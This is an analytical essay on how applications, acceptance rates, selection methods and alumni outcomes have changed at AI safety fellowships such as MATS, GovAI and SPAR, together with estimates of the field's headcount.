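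A constant growth rate fits MATS applications fairly well from summer 2024 but poorly from summer 2023. Constant growth from 1,184 applications in summer 2024 to 2,210 in summer 2026 would have given about 1,618 in summer 2025, and the actual total was 10 percent lower. Constant growth from 461 in summer 2023 to the same 2026 total would have given about 780 in summer 2024, but MATS received 1,184.

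There is only limited evidence that application growth sped up. Summer applications grew 23 percent and then 52 percent, and the second increase took only nine months. But these are only two growth rates, and two rates will almost always differ. About 160 more applications in spring 2025 would have made them equal. The pattern also disappears if 2024 is included, because summer applications grew 157 percent that year.

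The easier first stage that MATS introduced for summer 2026 could also have produced the apparent acceleration by itself. By Kidd's figures, at least 1.3 people used to start an application for each one who finished. If the new system kept everyone who would once have given up, the old one would have produced about 1,700 completed applications, a rise of 17 percent instead of 52. That extreme case is unlikely, but growth would match the previous summer's rate if the new system accounted for only 424 of the 2,210 applications, or 19 percent.

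The increase in places explains the rise in applications least well at MATS, where summer places doubled from 60 to 120 between 2023 and 2026 while applications rose 4.8-fold. At GovAI, places rose by half in 2024 and applications rose 14-fold. In 2025, GovAI's places grew faster than its applications, by 125 percent compared with 86 percent, and much of both increases came from a third cohort. Supply probably matters most at BlueDot, whose monthly courses gave people many more chances to apply.

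Taken alone, the MATS figures fit steady growth after a large jump in early 2024 about as well as they fit any more elaborate pattern. Five counts, split between two seasons, are too few to support a much more detailed conclusion.

### GovAI before reasoning models

GovAI is a useful control because its applications grew so much before o1-preview was released. Garfinkel claims they grew more than 100-fold in the three years ending in 2024. GovAI received 670 applications in 2023 and 9,700 in 2024.

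GovAI's last application window known to have closed in 2024 closed on 11 August, before o1-preview was released. If GovAI counts applications by deadline or by the year a cohort starts, all 9,700 applications came before that release.

If GovAI counted applications by the date they arrived, its 2024 total includes some for the summer 2025 round, which was open by 18 December 2024 and closed on 5 January 2025. GovAI averaged 6,000 applications per cohort in 2025. If half that number had arrived in December, the 2024 total would still include 6,700 other applications, ten times the figure for 2023. Most of GovAI's growth therefore came too early for reasoning models to have caused it.

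Applications per cohort then grew much more slowly, by 24 percent in 2025. If the new Washington round drew only 1,000 applications, the two London rounds would have averaged 8,500. That would be 75 percent more than the 2024 average, still far below the previous year's growth.

This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from earlier AI systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and both got a great deal of attention, but GovAI received only 670 applications in 2023. If ChatGPT caused the later surge, the effect took a year or more to appear, and reasoning models might have a similar delay. The scholarship-listing sites explain the surge equally well without a delay.

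### SPAR's applications in 2026

SPAR's autumn 2026 round is the best candidate for a real jump. Applications rose from 2,400 for the spring 2026 round to 6,000, a 2.5-fold increase that Kairos says took six months. Applications to MATS grew 1.87-fold over two years.

Kairos also reports that many of the new people said their interest was triggered by Claude Mythos and an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It adds that far more people now seem to need little explanation to understand the risk of losing control of AI systems. Kairos's report is the most direct evidence that particular events brought people in, although it gives no percentages and doesn't say how Kairos asked.

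Part of the rise has ordinary causes. In January 2026, Gaspar's forum page carried a reminder that SPAR would probably not run another round until autumn, so some people who became interested in spring had to wait. If the autumn window closed in August, as it did in 2025, interest had built up for seven months, compared with five before the spring round. Scaling the spring round's 2,400 applications up for the longer gap gives about 3,400, which leaves a further rise of almost 80 percent unexplained. Students may also find autumn more convenient, but SPAR has not published an autumn 2025 total for comparison.

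A reply on the same forum page gives a total of 1,500 applications for an unnamed round. If that round was autumn 2025, applications rose 60 percent by spring 2026, then 150 percent from spring to autumn, which is the pattern expected from a jump in 2026. If it was an earlier round, the two increases can't be compared this way.

Kairos says that many more of the applications are now low quality and that good ones have increased more slowly. The number of people SPAR would want to admit has therefore grown less than total applications, which rose 2.5-fold. Kairos was also announcing $50 million in funding and ten job openings, so it had a reason to present the field as growing fast.

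Kairos reports that many more people are dropping out of university to work on AI safety, or leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to learn the necessary skills. Giving up a degree or a salary is a much stronger sign that people believe the problem is urgent than a rise in applications, which may mean little because applying takes only a few hours. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now start doing useful work within 5 to 9 months, compared with 1 to 3 years when it began in 2024.

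Totals from two MATS application rounds could show whether other programs had the same experience as SPAR, since the June and September 2026 deadlines both came after Claude Mythos Preview, but those totals are still missing. Monthly or weekly figures would be more useful. BlueDot runs courses every month, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, takes requests for calls all year, but neither of them seems to have published sign-ups by date, and neither does ARENA seem to have done so. People outside these organisations therefore can't check whether interest rose in the weeks after a particular model release.

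### What people say brought them in

In its 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked people to name the main influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60 percent named at least one program or organisation that the funder's own team supported. University groups came first, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent and effective altruism conferences at 12 percent. Eleven percent named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety.

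No AI model appears in the published list of common answers, although ChatGPT was already out. But the answers mostly reflect earlier years, and people may remember a friend or a conference more easily than the news that made them receptive. The survey predates reasoning models, and the essay gives no results from a similar 2020 survey that could show a trend.

In the same essay, nine people describe how they entered the field, and only Adam Kaufman says that improvements in language models changed his mind. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, was given a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, went to a workshop, met someone who needed a teaching assistant for a bootcamp and stayed in California for six weeks instead of three days. These people were chosen partly because they already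 do notable work, so most entered the field too early to have been influenced by agents.

Even so, their stories suggest that news about AI could make someone curious, but that a person or an event usually turned that curiosity into a job. If that is still true, a new model would first draw more people to university groups and introductory courses, and fellowship applications would rise only later. According to the essay, though, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas now they more often encounter it directly.

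At least one applicant's reasons are on record. The applicant wrote the account of Cotra's forecast in response to an application question about a recent paper or post that had influenced their view of AI safety, and chose an article about how quickly agents were improving. But the question asked for something recent, so the answer doesn't show what first interested the applicant in the field. Programs that ask this kind of question have thousands of answers and could count how many mention a particular model.

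### Other possible causes

Higher pay can't explain much of any rise in applications at MATS, where the weekly stipend barely changed before the winter 2027 round. At GovAI, the effect of higher pay could easily be mistaken for an effect of reasoning models. The stipend rose from £9,000 to £11,000 with the summer 2025 round, the first whose application window opened after o1-preview was released. That was also the first summer cohort in London instead of Oxford. If GovAI published an unusually high application total for that round, the cause could be the new model, the better pay or the move, and the timing wouldn't show which.

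Advertising for the fellowships spread gradually. DMANET's *MATS Summer 2025 Applications Closing Soon!* (2025) went out to an academic mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms three days before the April deadline. By June 2026, MATS was also on the scholarship site Opportunity Desk, where Ogar's *MATS Program Autumn 2026 ($12.5k stipend)* (2026) listed it under opportunities for Africa. GovAI had been on the same site since at least August 2024. If scholarship sites caused much of GovAI's growth, they could do the same for MATS, and a high number of applications for autumn 2026 would be weaker evidence of interest in AI safety.

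A poor job market for junior programmers is another possibility. Large technology companies began cutting staff in late 2022, before any of these windows, so the dates are no help. The applicants' education is more useful. Multiplying the shares in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* by the size of each pool gives these approximate numbers:

| Highest level | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Winter 2026 |
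|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 521 | 523 | 334 | 454 |
| Master's | 379 | 480 | 299 | 467 |
| Doctoral | 237 | 393 | 211 | 363 |

Between the two summers, the number of applicants with a bachelor's degree did not change, and nearly all of the growth came from people with master's or doctoral degrees. Between the two winters, the number of bachelor's applicants rose by 36 percent and the number of doctoral applicants by 72 percent. Unemployed recent graduates therefore can't have been the main source of growth in 2025, although some people with higher degrees may also have had trouble finding work. This comparison isn't possible for summer 2026 because a quarter of the education data is missing.

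AI-written applications are a more serious problem for that round. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector flagged at least one answer from 772 (37 percent) of the 2,104 applicants whose text it checked. Removing all flagged applicants would leave about 1,430, slightly fewer than the total for summer 2025, so in the most extreme case AI-written text could account for the entire rise.

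The true effect must be much smaller. Many of the 772 would have applied anyway and used a model to save time, and the detector can wrongly flag people who used one only to correct their English. Some applicants in 2025 surely used AI too. If the detector would have flagged a quarter of the 2025 applicants, the number of unflagged applicants rose by about 31 percent between the two summers. MATS has not published the flagged share for 2025, so the actual increase is unknown.

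The detector flagged about half of the answers to the technical governance questions but about a third of those to the empirical research questions. If people are more willing to let a model write about policy, GovAI's written first stage would be especially easy to complete with a model. This could have added to the growth in GovAI's applications in 2024, when chatbots were already widely used.

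Forecasts that human-level AI would arrive soon could also have increased applications, and several reached large audiences. *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, came out in June 2024, two months before GovAI's August deadline. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems surpass humans within a few years, came out on 3 April 2025, in the middle of the MATS application window with the slowest growth. It can't have caused a large immediate jump in that window, though readers had only two weeks left to apply. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out during the next MATS window, on 16 September 2025. Applications were up 48 percent in that window, but coding agents had also been spreading for months, and MATS had begun to centralise its review.

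## What acceptance rates reveal

Acceptance rates fall when applications grow faster than places, but a low rate alone doesn't prove that the field turns away people it could use. MATS made offers to 5.7 percent of applicants in its summer 2026 round, and it has published enough about that round to check how far it turned away such people.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts:

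| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

In the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and picked research tracks. A language model screened out 212 people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard.

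The second stage removed far more. Language models graded the applications again, and for the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4:

- Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. A research grade of 3 added 1.5 points to an applicant's score if their experience was directly relevant, but 0.9 points if it was distant. Policy and governance applicants went through a different assessment, which MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes as replacing technical execution with analytical communication.

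Mentors took over selection in the third stage. The remaining applicants chose streams, and each stream's mentors could set work tests and hold interviews before ranking the people they wanted. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 applicants took an optional test of research judgement. The top-ranked people got offers, and the other 63 went on a waiting list.

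Two-thirds of unsuccessful applicants never reached a mentor. Zurek found that staff at these programs are usually very sceptical of using AI to review applications, except to reject obvious mismatches, but MATS relied on it for much more.

The number of applicants who reached mentors is uncertain. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* counts 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream in the third stage, 255 more than the table. Streams ranked 24 percent of the people who reached them if the table is right, or 18 percent if the higher count is. The overall offer rate is the same with both counts.

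The offer rate was 6.4 percent for applicants who picked the empirical track, 3.8 percent for policy and strategy, and 2.2 percent for compute infrastructure. An offer counts in every track the person picked, so some offers are counted more than once.

### How well the scores predict

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that in a random pair of empirical-track applicants, one ranked by at least one stream and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This figure is inflated because mentors rarely got the chance to rank applicants whom the score had eliminated. Among applicants who reached mentors, the figure was 68 percent. The score is therefore useful for removing weak applications but not very good for choosing among the rest.

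The language model also advised on whether each applicant suited each stream. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended 97.7 percent of the pairings that mentors later ranked. But it recommended 91 percent of all pairings, so choosing the same share at random would have captured about 91 percent of the ranked ones.

Predicting whom mentors will choose is also easier than predicting who will do good research. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looked at three earlier cohorts and found that information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. (The accompanying text says under 25 percent in every cohort, but two of the three figures are higher.) Each analysis covered only 55 to 67 fellows, all of whom had passed selection. Applications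 might predict more if weaker candidates had also taken part, but this can't be tested because rejected applicants have no mentor ratings.

The coding test did worse. In the same three cohorts, MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that test scores predicted admission fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The newer AI-graded score has had one outside check, in a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI that set a five-hour engineering exercise. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the two scores, but only 87 people completed the exercise, and nearly all of them already had high AI-graded scores.

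MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 14 applicants whom MATS advanced as an exception for their excellent coding-test results. Streams ranked five of them (36 percent), compared with 19 percent of all empirical applicants in the third stage, though the difference could be luck. MATS concludes that the exception clearly added value, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who advanced normally. But those low scorers had an average empirical score of 0.06 out of 4, so they had probably qualified through another track, which makes them a less fair comparison.

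The results for Neel Nanda's trainees cast more doubt on the score. Of the 23 who applied, nine passed the second stage and 14 failed it. Streams ranked five of those who passed and eight of those who failed, almost the same proportion. Nanda runs his own selection process and presumably knew his trainees' work, so he had much better information than an application form provides. He may also have favoured people he had taught.

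### Rates over time

In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd gives MATS's acceptance rate as 33 percent in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of completed applications. The rates in between can be calculated from the cohort sizes:

| Cohort | Admitted ÷ applications | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 60 ÷ 461 | 13.0% |
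| Winter 2023–24 | 63 ÷ 429 | 14.7% |
| Summer 2024 | 80–90 ÷ 1,184 | 6.8–7.6% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80–90 ÷ 878 | 9.1–10.3% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 ÷ 1,454 | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 ÷ 1,296 | 6.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 126 offers ÷ 2,203 | 5.7% |

The winter 2026 figure is based on the 87 people that MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* lists under that cohort. Most of the decline had happened by summer 2024, before the first reasoning model came out.

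It isn't clear that MATS became harder to enter between summer 2025 and summer 2026. Kidd's 4.3 percent acceptance rate for 2025 implies that about 2,280 people started an application, of whom 1,454 finished. The first stage was easier in 2026, so that year's 5.7 percent isn't directly comparable with the 2025 rate for either started or finished applications.

The acceptance rate also depends on who counts as accepted. MATS's data for winter 2026 show 117 successful applicants with coding-test scores, or 9.0 percent of completed applications, but only 87 fellows. Some people may have declined, or the 117 may include a waiting list. One applicant that winter, yeedrag, had heard that the rate was 8 percent.

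Other programs' rates have moved in different directions:

| Program | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2023 | 3.6% | 24 ÷ 670 |
| GovAI, 2024 | 0.37% | 36 ÷ 9,700 |
| GovAI, 2025 | 0.45% | 81 ÷ 18,000 |
| Pivotal, 2025–2026 | 3–3.5% | Pivotal's estimates |
| ERA, 2023 | 5% | ERA |
| ERA, winter 2026 | about 1% | yeedrag's recollection |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | about 18% | yeedrag |
| SPAR, autumn 2026 | over 8% | more than 500 expected ÷ 6,000 |

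GovAI's rates are based on the assumption that all the applications it reported were for the fellowship. With the lower count of 74 fellows, the 2025 rate is 0.41 percent. The rate rose slightly that year because places grew faster than applications.

In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal replied to a reader who thought fellowships were getting more competitive every year. Its rough guess was that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed largely constant for about two years because places had grown with interest. At a constant 3.5 percent, Pivotal's growth from 15 places to 38 would mean its applications rose from about 430 to 1,090. The guess fits MATS reasonably well from summer 2024 but not GovAI, whose rate fell in 2024 to a tenth of its earlier level. SPAR's rate seems to have halved after Pivotal wrote this.

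Mentors face more competition too. Kidd reports that MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026.

### When people apply to several programs

Suppose 5,000 people each apply to four programs that have 1,000 places between them. The programs receive 20,000 applications and accept 5 percent on average. But if nobody takes two places, 1,000 of the 5,000 people get in, which is 20 percent.

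The share would be lower if some people received several offers and programs didn't replace those who declined. If everyone had an independent 5 percent chance at each of the four programs, 18.5 percent would get at least one offer (1 − 0.95⁴). The share could be as low as 5 percent if the programs all chose the same strong candidates. Waiting lists bring it back toward 20 percent by giving declined places to other applicants.

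This also happens within MATS. Third-stage applicants applied to eight or nine streams on average. Streams ranked only 2.8 percent of the applications they received (257 of 9,143, excluding Nanda's stream), but 18 percent of applicants were ranked by at least one stream.

MATS concludes that applying to more streams helps very little, since stronger candidates apply more widely, but its own numbers don't support this very well. When it considered score and number of streams together, the number of streams had the larger effect. People who applied to three to five streams were also more than three times as likely to get a ranking as those who applied to one or two (18.7 percent versus 5.5 percent), despite nearly identical average scores. Those scores are for empirical work, however, and may be a poor guide to applicants in other tracks.

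For the field as a whole, the size of the effect depends on how many programs people apply to. With 20,000 applications and 1,000 places:

| Programs per person | People applying | Largest share who could get a place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20% |
| 7 | 2,857 | 35% |

yeedrag applied to seven programs. So did the MATS fellow who wrote *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*. People who write about applying have probably done more of it than most, so the average must be lower, perhaps two to four. That is a guess, because the programs don't publish the overlap between their applicants. Offers do pile up on the same people. yeedrag got three and turned down a final interview at a fourth program. The applicant who wrote *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* had offers from five mentors and went elsewhere.

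Many people also get in on a later attempt. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2 percent of returning applicants for summer 2026, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Returning applicants were about a quarter of the pool but 46 percent of those ranked. They may have improved, learned how to write the application, or been stronger to begin with, since those who came close are more likely to try again. Whatever the reason, the rate for a single round understates the chance that someone who keeps applying eventually gets in.

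### Do low rates mean wasted talent?

When MATS was still accepting about 15 percent of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety research. Applications predict later performance only weakly, so programs probably still reject people who would have done as well as some of those they accept.

Reviewers also have little time to judge each application accurately. The average MATS stream received about 200 applications, so spending ten minutes on each would take more than 30 hours. Mistakes happen after the review too. SPAR rejected yeedrag, an applicant, from every project even though two mentors had wanted to accept them, and this became clear only when the mentors got in touch to ask what had happened.

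But a low rate can also mean that most applicants aren't suitable. GovAI's rate fell by 90 percent in one year, and the quality of its rejected applicants probably didn't rise by nearly as much. Zurek also found that many research fellowships, and at least a few in governance, admitted fewer people than they had room for. That finding comes from unpublished research, with no figures for how many places stayed empty. If it is right, adding places alone would not have increased admissions to those programs.

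A program can receive hundreds of applications and still have empty places, for example because it sets a fixed standard and too few applicants meet it. Someone who has worked on admissions for ML4Good gives the example of a camp with room for 25 people that receives 100 applications, of which 15 pass. Empty places then suggest that either the applicants are too weak or the standard is too high. Because selection is so noisy, a very high standard will exclude some people who would have done well.

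A program can also have enough good candidates but no match for a particular mentor. In summer 2026, four MATS streams ranked nobody, although each had between 130 and 252 applicants and none was known to have withdrawn. MATS still made slightly more offers than its planned 120. But a smaller program with four such mentors would have had unfilled places, and it couldn't have filled them itself, because mentors generally choose their own fellows.

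Finally, when people accept another program's offer, the place they turn down may be hard to fill at short notice. Their talent isn't wasted, though, because they are training elsewhere.

The MATS waiting list gives a better idea of how many people a program could have used. Streams had ranked all 63 people on it, so with more money and mentors' time, MATS could probably have enlarged its cohort by half. The true number of suitable people is higher, since mentors with one or two places have little reason to rank everyone they like, and they never saw most of the applicants. But it is probably much closer to 63 than to the 2,077 who didn't get an offer. MATS could find out more by sending mentors a random sample of the applicants it had rejected by score, without identifying them as rejected.

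### Skill, ambition and concern about risk

Tougher competition may also change what kind of person gets in. Kidd wrote in his essay that the bar had risen with every MATS cohort. His main critic in the discussion of the essay hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. The critic says that the typical participant has got steadily worse, and claims that by the end of the program half can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

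The critic argues that the more people compete for a fellowship that leads to well-paid jobs at AI companies, the harder they will try to look like what the program wants. The critic therefore sees the fall in MATS's acceptance rate, which Kidd had cited in reply, as support for the complaint.

Kidd disputes the claim about half the fellows, based on his own experience. He agrees that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and thinks this is good. In his view, MATS has moved from theoretical to empirical mentors. He says these mentors increasingly want people who can carry out research well, and that they think the rest can be learned on the job. He expects this to change somewhat as AI takes over more of the experimental work. He also argues for growing the field, because he expects a larger field to achieve more overall even if its researchers are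 weaker on average.

One participant who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts guesses that quality fell slightly, though the 2023 cohort also had more people who were very incompetent. This person met some fellows in 2025 who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but found most fellows very concerned about it. Another commenter's explanation is that people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the first cohorts, leaving fewer of them for later ones. A MATS mentor doubts that programs should select technical researchers for concern about risk, and would rather have people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works. The mentor thought most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session were shallow.

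Average mentor ratings provide little support for either side. On a ten-point scale, they were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, which is neither the consistent rise that Kidd describes nor the decline that the critic sees. The mentors also changed between cohorts, and the critic argues that ratings would go up anyway if more mentors wanted only technical skill.

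MATS fellows with higher coding-test scores tended to get lower ratings for "mission alignment", with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in three cohorts. Selection alone could produce this pattern, so it doesn't necessarily support the critic. Someone with a poor coding score needed another strength to get in, and for some that was probably commitment to AI safety. Coding skill and commitment could then be negatively related among fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants.

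The other piece of evidence favours Kidd. For summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and compared their answers with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1 percent of the fifth of applicants whose answers matched the reference most closely, compared with 3.8 percent of the fifth whose answers matched it least. The people who get through are therefore more likely to share MATS's view of the risks, or at least to know it. An ambitious applicant could learn the expected answer without believing it, which is the critic's worry. The comparison also can't show whether concern about risk has declined, because MATS has published it for only one cohort.

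### What applying costs

Applying to seven programs took yeedrag about 60 hours: 22 for MATS, 17.5 for Astra, 9 for SPAR and between 3 and 4 for each of the other four. The hours an application took had little to do with the odds of an offer. ERA took three and a half hours of work from the first form to the offer, though yeedrag believed its offer rate was about 1 percent.

The new MATS process should save most rejected applicants the questions for particular streams, which took up more than half of yeedrag's time there.

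Applicants can also face technical and scheduling problems. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, written by someone who moved from South Africa to join MATS, describes monitoring software that cancelled one test without explanation and would not work over home internet in another. Several programs also set deadlines on the same weekend. The piece argues that this favours people with free time over people with jobs, and makes good candidates look worse than they are.

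Pivotal suggests treating an application as a bet:

Expected value = chance of a place × (money + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

"Money" is the stipend plus travel, housing and meals. "Other benefits" include contacts, career prospects and the good the research might do. Pivotal sets the value of information at £10. Its two invented applicants come out as follows:

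| | Undergraduate | Professional, 3 hours | Professional, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Money | £7,500 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Other benefits | £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Alternative | £3,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying | £80 | £180 | £120 |
| Expected value | +£180 | −£20 | +£40 |

The undergraduate should apply despite having a below-average chance of acceptance, since the break-even chance is 0.6 percent. If the application took 22 hours instead of four, the break-even chance would be 3.4 percent. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to the other benefits, and that value is largely a matter of taste.

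One applicant replied that the time spent on an application would often otherwise go to another application, not to free time. Interviews teach people more than form rejections do, so programs with better odds also provide more useful information. The applicant also suspected that a few people have a good chance and most have almost none. Pivotal thought that the value people put on their time accounts for most of this, but conceded that people should also count the contacts and other benefits of their current job.

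Pivotal gains from having more applicants, though some people who use its calculator are advised not to apply. The calculation is also different for the field as a whole, because each person may be right to apply, but an extra application doesn't create an extra place. At a 3.5 percent acceptance rate, there are about 29 applications for each place. If each application takes three hours, applicants spend about 86 hours per place, nearly a quarter of the working hours in a nine-week fellowship.

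### Passing on rejected candidates

Programs could recover some of that effort by sharing what they learn about applicants. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that they write letters of recommendation for promising people they reject, giving specific strengths, weaknesses and the reason for the decision, so that another fellowship could fast-track them. The piece suggests that only the largest programs could establish this practice.

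*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Almost all encourage people to apply again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which isn't much help to applicants who have already taken its courses. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, including one that puts applicants who came close on a waiting list and one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. The essay recommends direct referrals between programs, a shared database of rejected candidates and a common application platform.

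It also raises doubts about all of these. Programs may not trust each other's judgement or have time to make referrals, and a database could conflict with data-protection law. Applicants tailor their applications, so it can be hard to tell which other program would suit them. Still, someone was already building a database in 2026, and Astra accepts the references and coding-test scores that applicants submitted to MATS.

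Sharing verdicts can also spread one program's mistake to the others. A good candidate wrongly rejected by one of four programs still has three chances if the others judge independently, but may be rejected by all four if they rely on the first program's opinion. Sharing only positive recommendations avoids most of this problem, as long as programs don't count the lack of one against anyone. Sharing test results and references is safer still, because each program can make up its own mind. A common platform would also show how many different people apply to the field in a year, which no program can work out from its own records.

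## Field headcount and what happened to alumni

Fellowships enlarge the field only if the people they train find work in it. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish fellowships in 2026, there will be about twice as many graduates that year as there were workers in the field in 2025.

### McAleese's count

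McAleese counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their working time on AI safety count as one. The 2025 figures update McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022).

| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

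McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, and Kidd supplied further data. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of people working on AI safety. The largest technical entries include the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and Google DeepMind with 30. On the non-technical side, the European AI Office has 50 and GovAI has 40. Two versions of the count are online, with 620 or 604 active technical FTEs and 489 or 500 non-technical ones.

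Commenters, some of them on the staff of the organisations, disputed several entries:

| Organisation | McAleese's figure | Commenters' correction |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | about 18 |
| Google DeepMind, technical | 30 | over 40 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 | about 6 |
| Apart Research | 50, in two entries | one entry, of 10 or 40 |

These errors partly cancel out, but the omissions probably all make the total too low. McAleese agreed with a commenter that the count really measures people at AI safety organisations. It misses academics who work on safety without calling it that, as well as many Chinese groups, and it includes almost no independent researchers apart from a few one-person entries. It also seems to leave out fellows, since it lists MATS with 20 people when the programme's latest cohort had 98 fellows.

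McAleese also fitted growth curves to the data for 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21 percent a year for technical FTEs and about 30 percent for non-technical ones, although a straight line fitted the non-technical data well. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that the whole field was growing about 25 percent a year, and credited the figure to McAleese.

The curves understate growth because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onward. Someone who was in the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 researchers that year, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese accepted the correction.

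Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals gives growth of 40 percent a year, which is probably too high, because McAleese found organisations in 2025 that the earlier list had missed. Another commenter noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100 between the two versions. The commenter argued that the current count could be 50 to 100 percent too low if later versions keep adding people whom earlier ones missed. Part of the 2016 revision came from the new assumption about organisations' past size, so it is weaker evidence of an undercount than the full increase suggests.

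Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Growth of 25 percent would have brought the total to about 1,375 by September 2026, and growth of 40 percent to 1,540. BlueDot Impact tells prospective students that "only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well", but it doesn't explain the number, which may include people in biosecurity.

### What counts as staying in the field

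Programs' figures for their alumni range from 25 to 80 percent, largely because they measure different things.

| Program | Share | Whose outcomes | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 alumni of the first four programs | Working or interning in alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently |
| MATS | 80% | Alumni from before 2025 | Work in AI safety |
| MATS | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | Work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
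| GovAI | about 60% | Fellows a year after finishing | A longer-term role in AI governance |
| Nine fellowships | about 80% | 647 people with LinkedIn profiles | Work in AI safety, as judged by the compiler |
| BlueDot | 25% | Graduates within six months | "Impactful roles" |

GovAI's definition is the strictest. GovAI says the other 40 percent are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, which include AI safety outside governance. A fellow who became a technical safety researcher would therefore lower GovAI's figure but raise MATS's. The two programs may keep similar shares of their alumni in AI safety as a whole.

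Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that 80 percent of all 446 MATS fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, but added that some were independent researchers living on grants, which is much less secure. MATS now gives 75 percent for everyone who took part before 2026. About 180 of the 446 were in the two 2025 cohorts. If 80 percent of the earlier alumni are still in the field, the new figure implies about 68 percent for the 2025 alumni. Some of them may still be finishing degrees, so their share could rise. Some older alumni may also have left the field.

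BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say whether people who already had one count. In an early version of its alignment course, 18 of the 342 people admitted (5 percent) were already working on AI safety. With the same baseline for recent courses, BlueDot could show how many graduates had changed jobs.

### Missing alumni and missing comparisons

MATS sent its 2024 survey to about 157 alumni, of whom 72 replied and 56 said they were in the field. The true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the alumni who didn't reply were in the field, to 90 percent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. Alumni with good news were probably more willing to reply, which would make the share among respondents higher than the true share.

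The survey may also have missed alumni who went to work on making AI more capable. Only 1.4 percent of respondents said they did this. Someone at MATS has since put the ratio of safety roles to capabilities roles among alumni at 8 to 1. If 80 percent work in safety, about 10 percent work on capabilities, seven times the share in the survey. Some of the difference may come from alumni who changed jobs after answering.

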